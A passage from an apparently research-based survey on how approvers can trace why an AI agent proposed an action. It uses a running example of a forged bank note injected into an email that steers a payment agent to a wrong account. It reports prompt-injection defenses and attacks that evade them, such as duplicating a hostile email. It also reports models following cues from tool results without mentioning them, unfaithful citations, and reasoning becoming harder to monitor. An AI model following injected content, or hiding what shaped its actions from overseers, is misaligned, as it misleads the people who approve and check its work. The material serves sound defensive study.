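CausalArmor, Kim and colleagues' system, applies leave-one-out to proposed actions. When an agent is about to send, write or execute something, CausalArmor scores the user's request and each tool result. It divides every score by the length of the agent's output, so that one threshold can work for both long and short outputs. It then flags a tool result if

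score of the tool result > score of the request − τ

The designer chooses τ. At the default of 0, a tool result is suspicious if it had more influence than the user's request. In the first Arden example, the note scores 3.81 and the request 1.10, so CausalArmor would flag the email. A second model would then remove any instructions from the email, a placeholder would replace the agent's later reasoning, and the agent would choose an action again. CausalArmor does this automatically, but an approval screen could use the same comparison to warn that an email had more influence on a payment than the user's request.

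Kim and colleagues tested CausalArmor on AgentDojo. The table shows the results for the benchmark's main attack, a message written to look as if the user sent it.

| Agent's model | Successful attacks, without → with CausalArmor | Tasks completed when not attacked, without → with |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.5% → 0.6% | 53.6% → 56.3% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 2.3% → 0.0% | 89.4% → 82.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5.1% → 0.1% | 92.8% → 86.6% |

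The two stronger models resisted most of these attacks without CausalArmor, which lowered their task completion rates by six to seven percentage points. CausalArmor helped more against an attack that imitated a system error, reducing its success rate against Claude 4 Sonnet from 19.0% to 0.5%. When there was no attack, CausalArmor increased running time by 22% to 30%. In a harder test, the attacker was a language model that could read the conversation and tailor its instructions. CausalArmor cut this attacker's success rate against Gemini 3 Pro from 88.9% to 3.7%, though all three models tested are now old.

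In the Arden example, CausalArmor might also flag the correct payment to account B, because it scores whole tool results against whole calls and the amount came from the email. A false flag does little harm if the cleaned email still contains the total, but an approver who received the same warning for every invoice would soon learn to ignore it.

Duplicated notes are a more serious problem. Each copy scores 0.01, and if the request still scores 1.10, CausalArmor flags neither copy. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could spread the influence over several inputs and suggest testing groups of inputs in future work. They argue that such attacks are hard to write because one passage usually has to trigger the action. That was true of the multi-step attacks they tested, but sending the same email twice takes no special skill.

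### A smaller model as a stand-in

The agents in these tests ran on commercial models that don't provide the necessary probabilities, so Kim and colleagues calculated the scores with Gemma 3 12B, a much smaller open-weight model. They gave Gemma the context and the agent's tool call. The score measures how much less likely Gemma would be to generate that call without a given input.

To justify trusting the substitute, they cite an earlier study of leave-one-out by Liu and others, which found a correlation of 0.94 between the scores of models that differed tenfold in size. They also compared several substitutes for an agent running on Gemini 3 Pro. Substitutes with more than 8 billion parameters caught most attacks, and those with more than 12 billion caught nearly all of them.

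The second test measures how well the stand-ins stop attacks, not how closely their scores match the agent's own. That may be enough for a security filter, because cleaning an email with a suspiciously high influence score from Gemma is a reasonable precaution, whatever caused Gemini's action. But when an approver reads "the bank note changed the agent's choice", that claim about Gemini is based on a measurement of Gemma. The influences on the two models could differ most when the stronger model uses a detail that the weaker one doesn't. For example, Gemini might choose account C because of a detail in an older contract, while the more obvious note scores highest on Gemma.

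A cautious developer would note on the approval screen that the scores came from a stand-in model rather than the agent. The developer could also check a sample of the scores by rerunning the agent without the flagged input. Kim and colleagues recommend checking the stand-in's behavior periodically and keeping its identity secret so that attackers can't test attacks on it.

### Rewording an input instead of removing it

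Removing text can create a context that never occurs in normal use. Without the user's request, the agent has an invoice and a supplier record but no task, so the 0.30 in the first example may be a poor guide to ordinary runs. If software deletes the supplier record but leaves the lookup that requested it, the model sees a tool call with no result. It may then repeat the lookup or report an error, which would make the payment less likely because the lookup has no result rather than because the account number is missing.

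The result can therefore depend on how the software removes or changes the input. It can delete the text, hide it from the model's attention, replace it with something neutral, or change one detail. Replacing "C" with "B" in the note tests whether the account number mattered, while deleting the note tests whether the whole message did.

*AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that removes commands from tool results but keeps the information. Before each tool call, the system makes a second version of the context with the same past actions and reworded tool results. By default, a language model rewrites code-like structures as plain sentences and instructions as reports. For example, a command to send a report becomes a neutral statement that the text contains a request to send it. A stricter setting also weakens any reasons the text gives for acting.

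The agent then chooses an action again, this time based on the second version. If it makes the same call, AttriGuard allows the original one. If it uses the same tool with different arguments, another language model judges whether the original call still fits the user's task. If it doesn't use the tool at all, AttriGuard blocks the call. These steps don't require probabilities or model weights.

No attack with a fixed text succeeded against AttriGuard in AgentDojo tests of four models. With AttriGuard, the share of tasks completed when not under attack rose from 57.6% to 67.4% for Gemini 2.5 Flash but fell from 59.8% to 54.4% for Llama 3.3 70B. The average time for a task under attack rose from 11 to 32 seconds for Gemini and from 14 to 41 seconds for Llama. He et al. left out 62 of the 944 attack cases, either because the user had told the agent to do whatever an outside text said or because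 the attack needed no tool.

In another test, an automated attacker could revise its text up to 200 times for each of 61 cases. It succeeded in 6.6% of cases against Gemini and 9.8% against Llama, compared with 25% to 82% for the other defenses tested. Every successful attack had a goal that could pass for part of the user's task. In most of them, the agent visited a website that supposedly had more information.

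The forged Arden note could get through in a similar way, because it needs only a false account number, not an order. After rewording, it might read "The text states that Arden's new account is C", and the agent could easily choose account C again. AttriGuard would then treat the payment as supported by the user's request. Deleting the note would show that the payment depended on it. AttriGuard can show that a call depended on someone's instructions, but it is not designed to detect dependence on a false fact. Similarly, He and colleagues note that their method can't verify content when the user has left the decision to that content.

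AttriGuard also raises more false alarms on long tasks, because every legitimate call has to pass the test. On travel tasks, which can need up to 18 tool calls, Llama's completion rate fell by about 20 percentage points. The AttriGuard paper suggests asking the user to confirm flagged calls instead of blocking them. The approver would then need to know what the flag means, for example that the agent did not repeat the call after AttriGuard reworded the instructions in an email.

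### When the action comes from training

A model also draws on what it learned in training, which editing the context cannot remove. Suppose a company trained its agent on past payments, and the model learned from them that Arden's account is B. The agent reads the supplier record and correctly proposes account B. Removing the record does not change the proposal, so the record's score is close to zero, even though it is the best evidence that the payment is right.

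Trinh and colleagues tested this effect by training three models further on cybersecurity texts. For each of 1,987 multiple-choice questions, they prepared six passages, three from the training texts and three from other texts. They then applied ContextCite and three other attribution methods to the original and further-trained versions of each model and compared the results.

Training often changed which passages ranked highest. Agreement between the rankings before and after training was between 0.34 and 0.56, on a scale that gives most weight to the top places and where 1 means identical rankings. For the three methods that measure changes in the output's probability, including ContextCite, scores for the same passages tended to fall after training because the models depended on them less.

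Trinh and colleagues also tried to use the scores to tell which passages came from the training texts. They looked only at questions that a model could answer without passages after training but not before. The best accuracy was 52%, compared with 50% for guessing. This result is weaker evidence than the change in rankings, because the labels record where each passage came from rather than whether the model relied on it, and a model may still use a passage it has seen in training. The study also tested models of 8 and 32 billion parameters on quiz questions rather than tool calls.

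A low score correctly shows that removing the input alone would change little, but the input may still be relevant. If every input has a low score, the action may come from training, or several inputs may be able to replace each other. Removing all the tool results at once can help distinguish these cases. If the agent still proposes account B with only its instructions and the request, it probably learned the account number in training. If it no longer does, at least one of the documents mattered, and the next step is to test them in groups.

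## Finding the earlier step that settled the action

The tests so far change the context of a single model call, the one that proposes the payment. But the agent may have settled on account C several steps earlier. Suppose the Arden run has these four steps:

1. The agent opens the invoice email.
2. It writes a plan: "Pay 4,180 dollars to Arden's new account, C."
3. It looks up the supplier record.
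4. It proposes the payment.

Deleting the note at step 4 would probably change little, because the agent has already copied account C into its plan. To find out how account C got there, someone has to go back to the recorded state at step 2, change one thing, and rerun the agent from that point to see whether the outcome changes. This method is called counterfactual replay.

In an example from *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026), a coding agent fixed a numerical bug by editing one line at turn 7, but the paper's method attributes the fix to turn 3, when the agent opened the test file. In a rerun, the agent opened the documentation instead, never found the right tolerance and failed. One rerun is weak evidence, as the paper acknowledges, but it illustrates why the explanation for a change may lie in an earlier step than the one that made it.

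Agents can also settle on an action partway through the reasoning for a single step. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) describes an experiment that cut off agents' written reasoning at many points and forced them to act. The average probability of the action they eventually took was 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning and 0.92 in the last quarter. In the 753 decisions where the agent also announced a choice in its reasoning, its preference nearly always settled before the announcement, by a median of 523 tokens.

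### How Causal Agent Replay works

Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, presents a tool for developers who know that a run went wrong and want to find the step responsible. It treats the run as a causal model, in which each item depends on earlier ones:

τ = [s₀, (a₁, o₁), (a₂, o₂), …, (aₙ, oₙ), y]

Here s₀ is the starting context, aₖ is the agent's action at step k, and oₖ is the tool result that follows. The model chooses each action partly at random, given everything in its context at that point. The last item, y, is a score between 0 and 1 for the outcome, calculated by a function the developer writes.

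The tool can intervene on a step in five ways.

| Intervention | What changes at the chosen step | Example from the Arden run |
|---|---|---|
| Resample | Only chance: the model chooses again from the same context | The agent writes a new plan |
| Action | The developer dictates the action | The plan names account B |
| Observation | The developer replaces a tool result | The email arrives without the note |
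| Context | The developer edits the history | The request regains the words "to the account on file" after a summary dropped them |
| Policy | Another model takes over from this step | A stronger model writes the plan |

After any of these changes, the agent makes all its later choices again. A single rerun could turn out differently by chance, so the tool runs many and reports the share with a bad outcome, along with a confidence interval.

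The search for the responsible step relies on resampling, which means having the agent choose again at a given step. If the agent then often avoids the bad outcome, the outcome was still open at that step. If it never does, the agent had probably already settled on the action.

### Why an irrelevant early step shows an effect

Suppose the company has learned that the note was forged, so a payment to account C counts as a bad outcome. A developer reruns the agent 40 times from each step. The results below are invented. The intervals are Wilson intervals, which suit percentages close to 0 or 100.

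| Step resampled | Reruns that still choose account C | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Opens the email | 16 of 40 (40%) | 26% to 55% |
| 2. Writes the plan | 18 of 40 (45%) | 31% to 60% |
| 3. Looks up the supplier record | 40 of 40 (100%) | 91% to 100% |
| 4. Proposes the payment | 40 of 40 (100%) | 91% to 100% |

Resampling step 1, where the agent opens the email, prevents the payment to account C in 24 of 40 reruns, slightly more than resampling step 2 does. The agent had little choice at step 1, since it needed the invoice. But every rerun from step 1 also resamples step 2, which gives the agent another chance to write a different plan. The size of the effect therefore doesn't show which step was responsible.

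Shah selects the latest step whose effect has a confidence interval that excludes zero. The original run ended with account C, so the share of bad outcomes starts at 100%. Resampling step 2 lowers it by 55 percentage points, to 45%, while resampling steps 3 and 4 doesn't lower it. The rule therefore selects step 2, which Shah calls the point of commitment.

Each percentage also estimates how likely the agent was, just before that step, to choose account C. The likelihood was 40% to 45% before the agent wrote the plan and close to 100% afterwards. The difference between 40% and 45% could easily be due to chance.

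A weakness of this rule is that it can select a step that had only a small effect. Suppose the agent detects the conflict with the supplier record in four of the 40 reruns from step 4 and switches to account B. The interval for account C would then be 77% to 96%, which excludes 100%, so the rule would select step 4 even though most of the change happened at step 2. More reruns can reveal smaller effects, so the selected step may move later as the developer adds reruns. An approver would learn more from all four percentages than from the name of one step.

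Resampling doesn't identify the note, either, because the agent opens the same email in every rerun. The developer would have to remove the note from the email and rerun step 2. If the agent then always chose account B, that would mean the note had made account C possible. If the note led the agent to choose account C in every rerun, resampling alone would find no point of commitment.

### Tests on artificial runs

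Shah tested the method on two small causal models with known answers. In one, the middle of three steps determined the outcome. The rule identified that step, and resampling the later step had no significant effect.

In the other case, the outcome was bad only if two steps both went wrong. A rule that selects one step can't represent shared responsibility, so the tool also estimates Shapley values for the steps. It assigned 0.44 and 0.45 to the two steps and about zero to a third, irrelevant step. The total was 0.909, compared with a true value of 0.91.

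These results show that the calculations work when someone has built the causal structure in advance, but they provide little evidence of accuracy on real agents. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) points out that Shah does not report how often a replay reproduces the recorded actions, or compare restored runs with live ones.

### Correcting a step with CausalFlow

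*CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a better choice at a given step would have made a failed run succeed. For each step, a language model writes three small corrections. CausalFlow substitutes each one and works out what would have followed. The step scores 1 if at least one correction turns the failure into a success, and 0 otherwise.

CausalFlow repaired 555 of 1,299 failed runs (42.7%) across four sets of tasks. The rate ranged from 21.9% on difficult web-search questions to 52.4% on school mathematics. On programming tasks, asking the model to revise its answer fixed more failures than CausalFlow did (80.3% versus 41.2%), but with larger edits. A high repair rate therefore doesn't show that a method has found the cause.

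Many of the 555 repairs are also predictions. CausalFlow reran programs, but for web-search and medical questions a language model judged whether the corrected run would have succeeded. Bonagiri and colleagues checked 30 repairs from each of these two groups by hand and found that about 91% of the web-search repairs and 86% of the medical ones were right.

A bigger problem for an approver is that the model that wrote the corrections could see the right answer, and someone deciding on the Arden payment has no right answer to supply. The model was instructed not to use the answer directly, but without it the repair rate on the web-search questions fell by 21 percentage points.

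### Replay on failed agent runs

A rerun can succeed by luck even if the change had no effect. Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repair or Resample?*, studied 536 failures by three systems of cooperating agents on web tasks. Restarting a task up to three times fixed 6.9% of the failures. In one of the fixed cases, the agents had to find how often it snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve. On the rerun, they gave the accepted answer but said they were relying on general weather patterns because they still hadn't found the data.

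Luan and colleagues then restored each run to a single step and intervened there. Intervening at the last step fixed 1.3% of failures, compared with 3.7% at a random step and 20.2% at a step that a monitor had flagged as suspicious. The monitor also supplied a specific repair instruction, so the choice of step doesn't explain the whole improvement.

Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, directly measured how often a failed run succeeds by luck when part of it is rerun. They collected 62 failed runs from a simulated back office for an online shop and asked 13 models to replace one action in each. Software restored the exact state before that action, made the replacement and let the original agent continue, five times for each replacement. As a placebo, the software did the same with the agent's original action. A model's score is the success rate with the replacement minus the rate with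 the placebo.

As a placebo, the software replayed the original action at random steps, and 27.7% of the continuations succeeded although nothing had changed. Grok 4.7 scored highest, at 51.3 points above the placebo, but the differences between models were too uncertain to rank them. When GPT-6.1 Sol had to replace the last action, its score fell from 45.2 to 28.1.

A correction can work even if it comes after the step where the trouble began. Canale and Soulis describe an agent that skips the refund policy at step 5 and issues the wrong refund at step 40. Making it read the policy at step 5 or correcting the amount at step 40 would help. Similarly, the Arden approver can refuse the payment at step 4, but has to look at step 2 to understand why the agent proposed it.

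### Finding the step by reading the transcript

Asking a model to read the transcript and name the responsible step takes much less compute than rerunning the agent. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, a benchmark of 184 failures in which human experts had labelled the decisive error. The paper's best method found the right step only 14.2% of the time. Shah cites this figure as the state of the art, as do Bonagiri and colleagues, but newer methods have overtaken it.

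*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reached 52.7% on the same benchmark. It first maps how later steps use the results of earlier ones, then traces errors through that map. On the longest runs, of 33 to 130 steps, it was right only 17.2% of the time. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) simply prompted recent commercial models to name the step. The best scores were 52.4% on short runs and 39.3% on longer ones.

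Deng and colleagues scored 80.3% on a newer benchmark, Who&When Pro, but the benchmark's failures are partly artificial. Its designers inserted errors into successful runs and kept the runs that then failed (*ReCast*, 2026). Some insertions left obvious clues. For one type of agent in the benchmark, choosing the last step that contains written reasoning finds the error 99.7% of the time (*Auditing Failure Attribution*, 2026).

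A method can also match the labels by guessing. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, found that always naming the last step matched the label in 67% to 96% of cases, without reading the run. In their own set of 596 failures, they could confirm a decisive step by replay in only 66, and on those the last-step guess was close to chance. In most of the others, the agent had given up, and the labeled step was where it stopped.

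Who&When and Causal Agent Replay also define the responsible step differently. Who&When labels the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the run succeed, while Causal Agent Replay selects the latest step at which choosing again could still have made it succeed. The two methods can therefore pick different steps in the same run without either being wrong.

### What stands in the way at approval time

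Cost is an obvious obstacle. A rerun from step 1 of the Arden example needs four model calls, a rerun from step 2 needs three, and so on, so 40 reruns from every step take 400 calls. For a run of n steps with K reruns from each, the number of calls is

K × n(n + 1) / 2

if the reruns are as long as the original. With 200 steps and 40 reruns from each, that is 804,000 calls for one approval.

A developer can instead test only the most promising steps. *Knowledge-Based Zero-Replay Debugging of Multi-Agent LLM Traces* (2026) presents a model that predicts which events would have a large effect, without replaying any. On kinds of runs it had not seen, its top five predictions recovered 93% of those events. However, the reference answers came from a fixed procedure, and the method still needs testing against random reruns.

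Tools with side effects are harder to handle because a rerun could send a real email or change the real supplier table. Shah's demonstrations therefore use mock tools that return prepared results, and real tools with side effects are outside the method's scope. The harness could return the results recorded in the original run, but only while the agent keeps making the same requests, which may not be for long. In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026), researchers took away a web agent's chosen action at the first step and let it choose another. The rerun's next action matched the original's in only 28.1% of pairs.

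Model services and websites also vary from one run to the next. Luan and colleagues' software restored the earlier steps exactly, but the same failure recurred in only 80.8% of attempts. When they restarted the whole task, it recurred in 68.0%. One Wikipedia request that had worked in the original run hit a rate limit in the replay. They also reran 54 successful runs three times each, and 85 of the 162 attempts failed, even with the model's randomness setting at zero. Shah recommends reporting how often replay reproduces the recorded actions, and found that a local model replayed exactly when it handled one request at a time with a fixed random seed.

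The record may be incomplete. Liu and Li (2026), in *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories*, note that text alone can't restore hidden state, undo irreversible operations or return an outside service to its earlier condition. *Agent-Safety Evaluations as Load-Bearing Evidence* (2026) proposes checking a record against six conditions before replaying it. One condition is that the environment and any side effects can be recreated, but the proposed record has no dedicated field for this. A harness that captures the full context and tool results would meet some of the other conditions.

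Replay could be practical for the Arden payment because the run is short and every step before the payment only reads data. A long run that has already changed several systems would be much harder to replay while an approver waits.

### Replacing the failure score

Most of this work starts with a run that someone knows has failed. The approver sees a payment that hasn't happened yet and may be correct, so there is no failure to score.

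The score can instead record whether a rerun ends in the same proposal. For Arden, y would be 1 if the agent again proposes to pay account C and 0 if it does anything else. The counts in the worked example would stay the same, but they would now support the statement "the agent settled on account C when it wrote its plan", which would be true whether or not the note was forged.

The developer has to define what counts as the same proposal. Scoring the tool, the amount and the account separately would show which parts of the payment could still change at each step. In the Arden run, the amount might be 4,180 dollars in every rerun while the account varied.

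A yes-or-no score also doesn't show what the agent proposed instead. Suppose that, of the 22 reruns from step 2 that avoided account C, 20 chose account B and two asked the user which account to use. An approver should see this because it shows that the agent often reached a different answer from the same information.

*Thought Anchors* offers a way to measure the whole change. *Thought Anchors* (2025) describes experiments that reran a model 100 times from each sentence of its reasoning and compared the resulting distributions using a measure called KL divergence:

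D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log(P(x) / Q(x))

For an approval, x would be a possible proposal, P its probability when the original step stays in place, and Q its probability when the agent chooses that step again. With the original plan, the agent always proposes account C, so P is 1. With a new plan, Q is 0.45. The divergence is log(1 / 0.45), or about 0.80 using natural logarithms. The divergence for steps 3 and 4 is zero.

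Changing one sentence may not remove the idea behind it, since the model can write the same thing again later. To address this, *Thought Branches* (2025) resamples repeatedly and counts how many rounds it takes for the idea to disappear. If account C kept returning after the developer resampled the plan, the cause would probably be something the agent had read.

*AgentSentry* (2026) uses replay before the agent acts. When a tool returns new content, the system saves the agent's state, then reruns the next decision under controlled changes to test whether the pending action depends on the user's task or on the tool's content. This requires no failure score. For Arden, the comparison could show that the choice of account C depended on the email.

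Neither a stable proposal nor a clear point of commitment shows that the action is right. The reruns could produce the same counts if Arden really had changed banks. Mehta (2026) warns in *When Agents Commit Too Soon* that repeated runs can agree closely even when all of them are wrong.

Canale and Soulis also tested models in a position closer to the approver's. Five models watched 87 runs, of which 62 were heading for failure, and saw each irreversible action before it took place. They didn't know how a run would end and could replace one action in each. Four of the five also diagnosed the 62 failures after the runs had ended. For three of them, the scores for diagnosis and live supervision did not clearly differ, but GPT-6.1 Sol scored 45.2 points as a diagnoser and 30.6 as a live supervisor. It tended to step in early and make the agent read another document, which left the agent free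 to make the same mistake later.

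## Whether the agent's stated reasons can serve as provenance

Asking the agent for its reasons takes one model call, compared with many for replaying a run. Often nobody needs to ask, because many current models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they act. An agent can also attach a short rationale to the proposed action or cite the documents it has read.

All three are declared links. If the agent writes "paying the account in the supplier record", the log proves only that the agent wrote those words.

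Approvers may not be able to read the original reasoning. *Beyond Training* (2026), which compares the controls that AI providers offer, notes that OpenAI gives customers summaries instead of the raw reasoning. Anthropic can return the full text or a summary, but as of May 2026 its Fable and Mythos models left the reasoning out by default. A model also writes the summary, and it could omit the one sentence about the bank note.

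### What a faithful explanation has to get right

An agent's explanation is faithful if it matches what influenced the action. It can serve as provenance only if every input it names changed the action and it omits no decisive input. Removing inputs to see whether the action changes can test both conditions.

Suppose the agent gives this rationale for the Arden payment: "Paying 4,180 dollars to Arden, as shown on the March invoice." The invoice does show that amount. But the rationale leaves out the bank note in the same email, which implies that the note made no difference. To check, a developer deletes the note, keeps the invoice total and reruns the agent from step 2, where it wrote its plan. Starting later would leave account C in the plan. In the earlier invented figures, the agent chose account C in 18 of 40 reruns from step 2 with the note in place. If it never chooses account C in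 40 reruns without the note, the rationale left out a decisive input.

The same method works for other rationales.

| Rationale | What the developer removes | Result | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| "As shown on the March invoice" | The note, but not the total | Account C disappears | The rationale omits a decisive input |
| "To the account in the supplier record" | The supplier record | The agent still chooses C | The rationale names an input that had no effect |
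| "To the new account given in the email" | The note, but not the total | Account C disappears | The rationale names the decisive input |

All three rationales accompany the same wrong payment, but the last one gives the approver a reason to telephone Arden.

Omissions are harder to test for than false mentions. A developer can test the inputs a rationale mentions by removing them, but has to guess which inputs it left out. Searching the record for account C's number would find the note, but not an input that influenced the agent without supplying any of the proposed action's text.

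### Inserting a hint

Researchers can plant an input themselves so that they don't have to guess what influenced the answer. They ask a model a question, then ask it again with a hint that favors a particular answer. When the answer changes to match the hint, they check whether the model's reasoning mentions the hint.

Turpin and others found in 2023 tests that models could follow a misleading feature of the prompt without mentioning it. *Mind the GAP* (2026) reports that in a 2025 study by Chen and others, models mentioned the hints they had used in fewer than 20% of cases.

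Those hints were in the user's message, but an agent gets much of its information from tools. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) compared the two sources. The study gave 15 open-weight models two-sided questions, such as how a county board should vote on resettling refugees, along with a cue about which side the user preferred. The cue came either in the user's message or in a tool result. It was either a plain summary or raw material, such as emails and browser history, from which the model had to infer the preference.

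A language model judged whether each answer followed the cue and, separately, whether the reasoning stated a decision to follow it. The main measure combines the two:

unreported following = F × (1 − S)

F is the share of answers that follow the cue, and S is the share of those answers whose reasoning states the decision to follow it. If F is 50% and S is 60%, then 20% of all answers (0.5 × 0.4) follow the cue without stating that decision in their reasoning.

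All 15 models stated the decision less often when the cue came from a tool result than when it came from a user message. The difference in S ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Unreported following was 3 to 21 points higher for tool results. Every model had its lowest S for raw material in a tool result, which is also how the forged note reaches the Arden agent.

The experiment is limited evidence about approvals. The researchers wrote the tool call in advance, so the models chose an answer, not an action. Some answers probably matched the cue by chance, so there was no influence to report in those cases. Answers matched the cue 58% of the time when the user's message stated it plainly and 43% when it was in raw tool output. Chance matches may therefore make up a larger share of the matches with tool output, which would explain part of the gap in reporting.

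A developer who adds "always cite your sources" to an agent's instructions can't assume that its rationales will become more complete. When Gema and colleagues told the models to attribute every relevant piece of information and explain how it shaped the answer, the gap in unreported following between tool results and user messages narrowed for seven models and widened for four. In four of the seven, it narrowed mainly because unreported following rose for user messages.

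### Changing the reasoning

Hint tests examine how inputs shape the reasoning. To test whether the reasoning then shapes the action, researchers keep the inputs the same, alter or delete one step of the model's saved reasoning, have the model finish from there, and compare the outcome with the original. If the outcome never changes, it didn't depend on that step. Lanham and others did this in 2023 by cutting reasoning short, adding mistakes to it and replacing it with filler.

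*Computation, Not Memory* (Mouseli and Moayedi, 2026) applied such tests to agents that issue commands. The agent had to archive unlocked files without touching locked ones. Occasional messages reported that a file's lock had changed but didn't give its new state, so the agent had to work that out from the history. Without written reasoning, 22.8% of Qwen3-8B's attempts to move or delete a file targeted a locked one, compared with 1.4% to 2.3% with reasoning. Filler of the same length did not produce this benefit. When the researchers inserted reasoning written for a slightly different history, the agent followed that reasoning even where it contradicted the agent's own history.

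In this task, the written reasoning controlled the action, but that doesn't make it a complete account of the inputs. The Arden agent might write "The payment should go to account C" and then act on that sentence. Deleting the sentence would change the payment, so the sentence would pass the editing test, but it wouldn't show where account C came from.

Old reasoning can also keep influencing an agent after the facts have changed. In one experiment, an earlier note correctly described a file as unlocked, and the file was then locked. Qwen3-8B still moved the file in 31 of 75 cases when it acted without fresh reasoning, and in 21 when it reasoned again first. The plan in the Arden run could have a similar effect, because the agent wrote it before opening the supplier record, though the experiment used small models in an artificial file system.

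Training can change how closely an agent follows its written reasoning. *Agentic Critical Training* (2026) describes a test on 400 pairs of actions from ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, in which researchers inserted a plausible but wrong rationale for one action in each pair. The original model chose that action 81.75% of the time, and a model trained to evaluate actions chose it 28.25% of the time. The trained model is less easily misled by bad arguments, but an approver could learn less about its choice from the written rationale.

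A third kind of test resamples the reasoning from a chosen sentence onward, as in *Thought Anchors* and *Thought Branches*. For Arden, a developer could cut the reasoning just before "The email gives new bank details", let the agent continue 40 times, and compare the payments with those from 40 runs that keep the sentence. Resampling produces text the model might plausibly write, whereas a sentence edited by hand might confuse it.

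In the grid-world experiment from *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, the agent's preferred action changed an average of six times and then settled, typically about halfway through the reasoning. Reasons in the second half may therefore come after the choice they seem to explain. Reasoning could still redirect the agent, though. When the researchers inserted the beginning of the agent's reasoning from a different decision, the action tended to follow the inserted text.

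### When the decision doesn't follow from the reasons

An agent can also state the right inputs and draw the wrong conclusion from them. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (Wang, 2026) tested this with poker agents because software can calculate a reasonable action for every hand. Each agent wrote its estimated chance of winning, the price of staying in the hand as a share of the pot, the rule it was applying, and its decision.

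The agents nearly always did what they had announced. The stated decision differed from the action in 0.7% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 1.4% for DeepSeek-Reasoner. Wang also tried to identify the decision by searching free text for phrases such as "should raise". With that method, the actions of Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite appeared to contradict their stated decisions in 22% to 26% of cases, mostly because the search picked up options the agent had considered and rejected. Developers who want to compare rationales with actions should therefore have the agent state its decision in a fixed format.

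The step from reasons to decision was less reliable. In one hand, Haiku put its chance of winning at 0.42 and the pot odds at 0.167. It correctly stated that it should raise if the first number exceeded the second by more than 0.05, but then called because the hand was "marginal". Such misapplied rules made up a third of Haiku's classifiable errors but only 8% of DeepSeek-Reasoner's. Nearly all of Haiku's were too cautious. Telling it to apply the rule mechanically cut them from 13.9% of decisions to 6.8%.

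An approver could catch such an error without a replay if the rationale is detailed enough. For example, "The user wants the account on file, the record lists B, so I will pay C" is visibly wrong. A one-line rationale would probably hide the contradiction.

### Citations the agent writes itself

Unlike a rationale, a citation points to a document that the approver can open. This doesn't establish provenance, because the document can contain the cited fact even if the model never used it. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) distinguishes citation correctness (the source supports the claim) from citation faithfulness (the model used the source to produce the claim). For example, a model can recall an answer from training and then attach a document that happens to agree.

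Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, estimate that about one in seven citations is unfaithful on questions based on Wikipedia. They compared an ordinary model with three search agents trained from it with rewards for correct answers. Two of the agents had about the same rate as the original model, and the third was slightly worse. Rewarding correct answers evidently does not train a model to cite the sources it used.

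An unfaithful citation isn't always harmful to an approver. If the agent proposes account B from memory but cites the supplier record, the approver can open the record and confirm the account. The citation misstates how the agent chose the account, but it still points to useful evidence. A citation to "Arden's invoice" for account C is more dangerous, because it leads to a genuine invoice total and may reassure the approver about the wrong thing.

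### Models that need to write less

Written reasoning can reveal an influence only if the model mentions that influence. Two reports from late 2026 suggest that models need to write less than before. Both concern monitorability, which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) defines in its *Technical primer* (2026) as how well people can tell from an AI system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended.

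AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) found that several of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add that some are weakening faster than they had expected. A Chinese news report on the tests, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), says that, without writing any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best was about six minutes. Recent models can also better control what they write in their reasoning when instructed to, but AISI has no figures on how often this happens in ordinary use.

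In OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Jeffrey Wang and colleagues measured how much models can do without written reasoning and how well they can control its content. Models that predict text better after initial training can do more without written reasoning, and some changes in architecture also increase this ability. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase models' control over their reasoning. Wang and colleagues call both measures imperfect stand-ins for monitorability, but they expect models' reasoning to become harder to monitor as models become more capable. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026), the blogger draganover compiles further evidence that models that predict text better also do more unwritten reasoning.

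A released model already shows a sign of this. The blog post *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI's safety documentation for GPT-6 Astra, which reports that Astra's reasoning contains less evidence of its misbehavior than earlier models' reasoning did of theirs.

The Arden payment needs far less thought than a competition problem. Even much older models could copy an account number from an email without written working, so the reasoning for such a simple action never had to mention the note. The trend therefore matters most for complicated actions, where approvers could until recently expect the agent to write out its main steps.

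### The case for reading the reasons anyway

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, argued that written reasoning gives people an unusual chance to spot an intention to misbehave before the model acts, but warned that this chance might not last. Later that year, OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reported that monitoring the reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. Some of its tests resemble the approver's problem. According to *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026), a second model in these tests reads the reasoning but not the final answer, and tries to identify an outside influence, such as a hint or a stored fact about the user.

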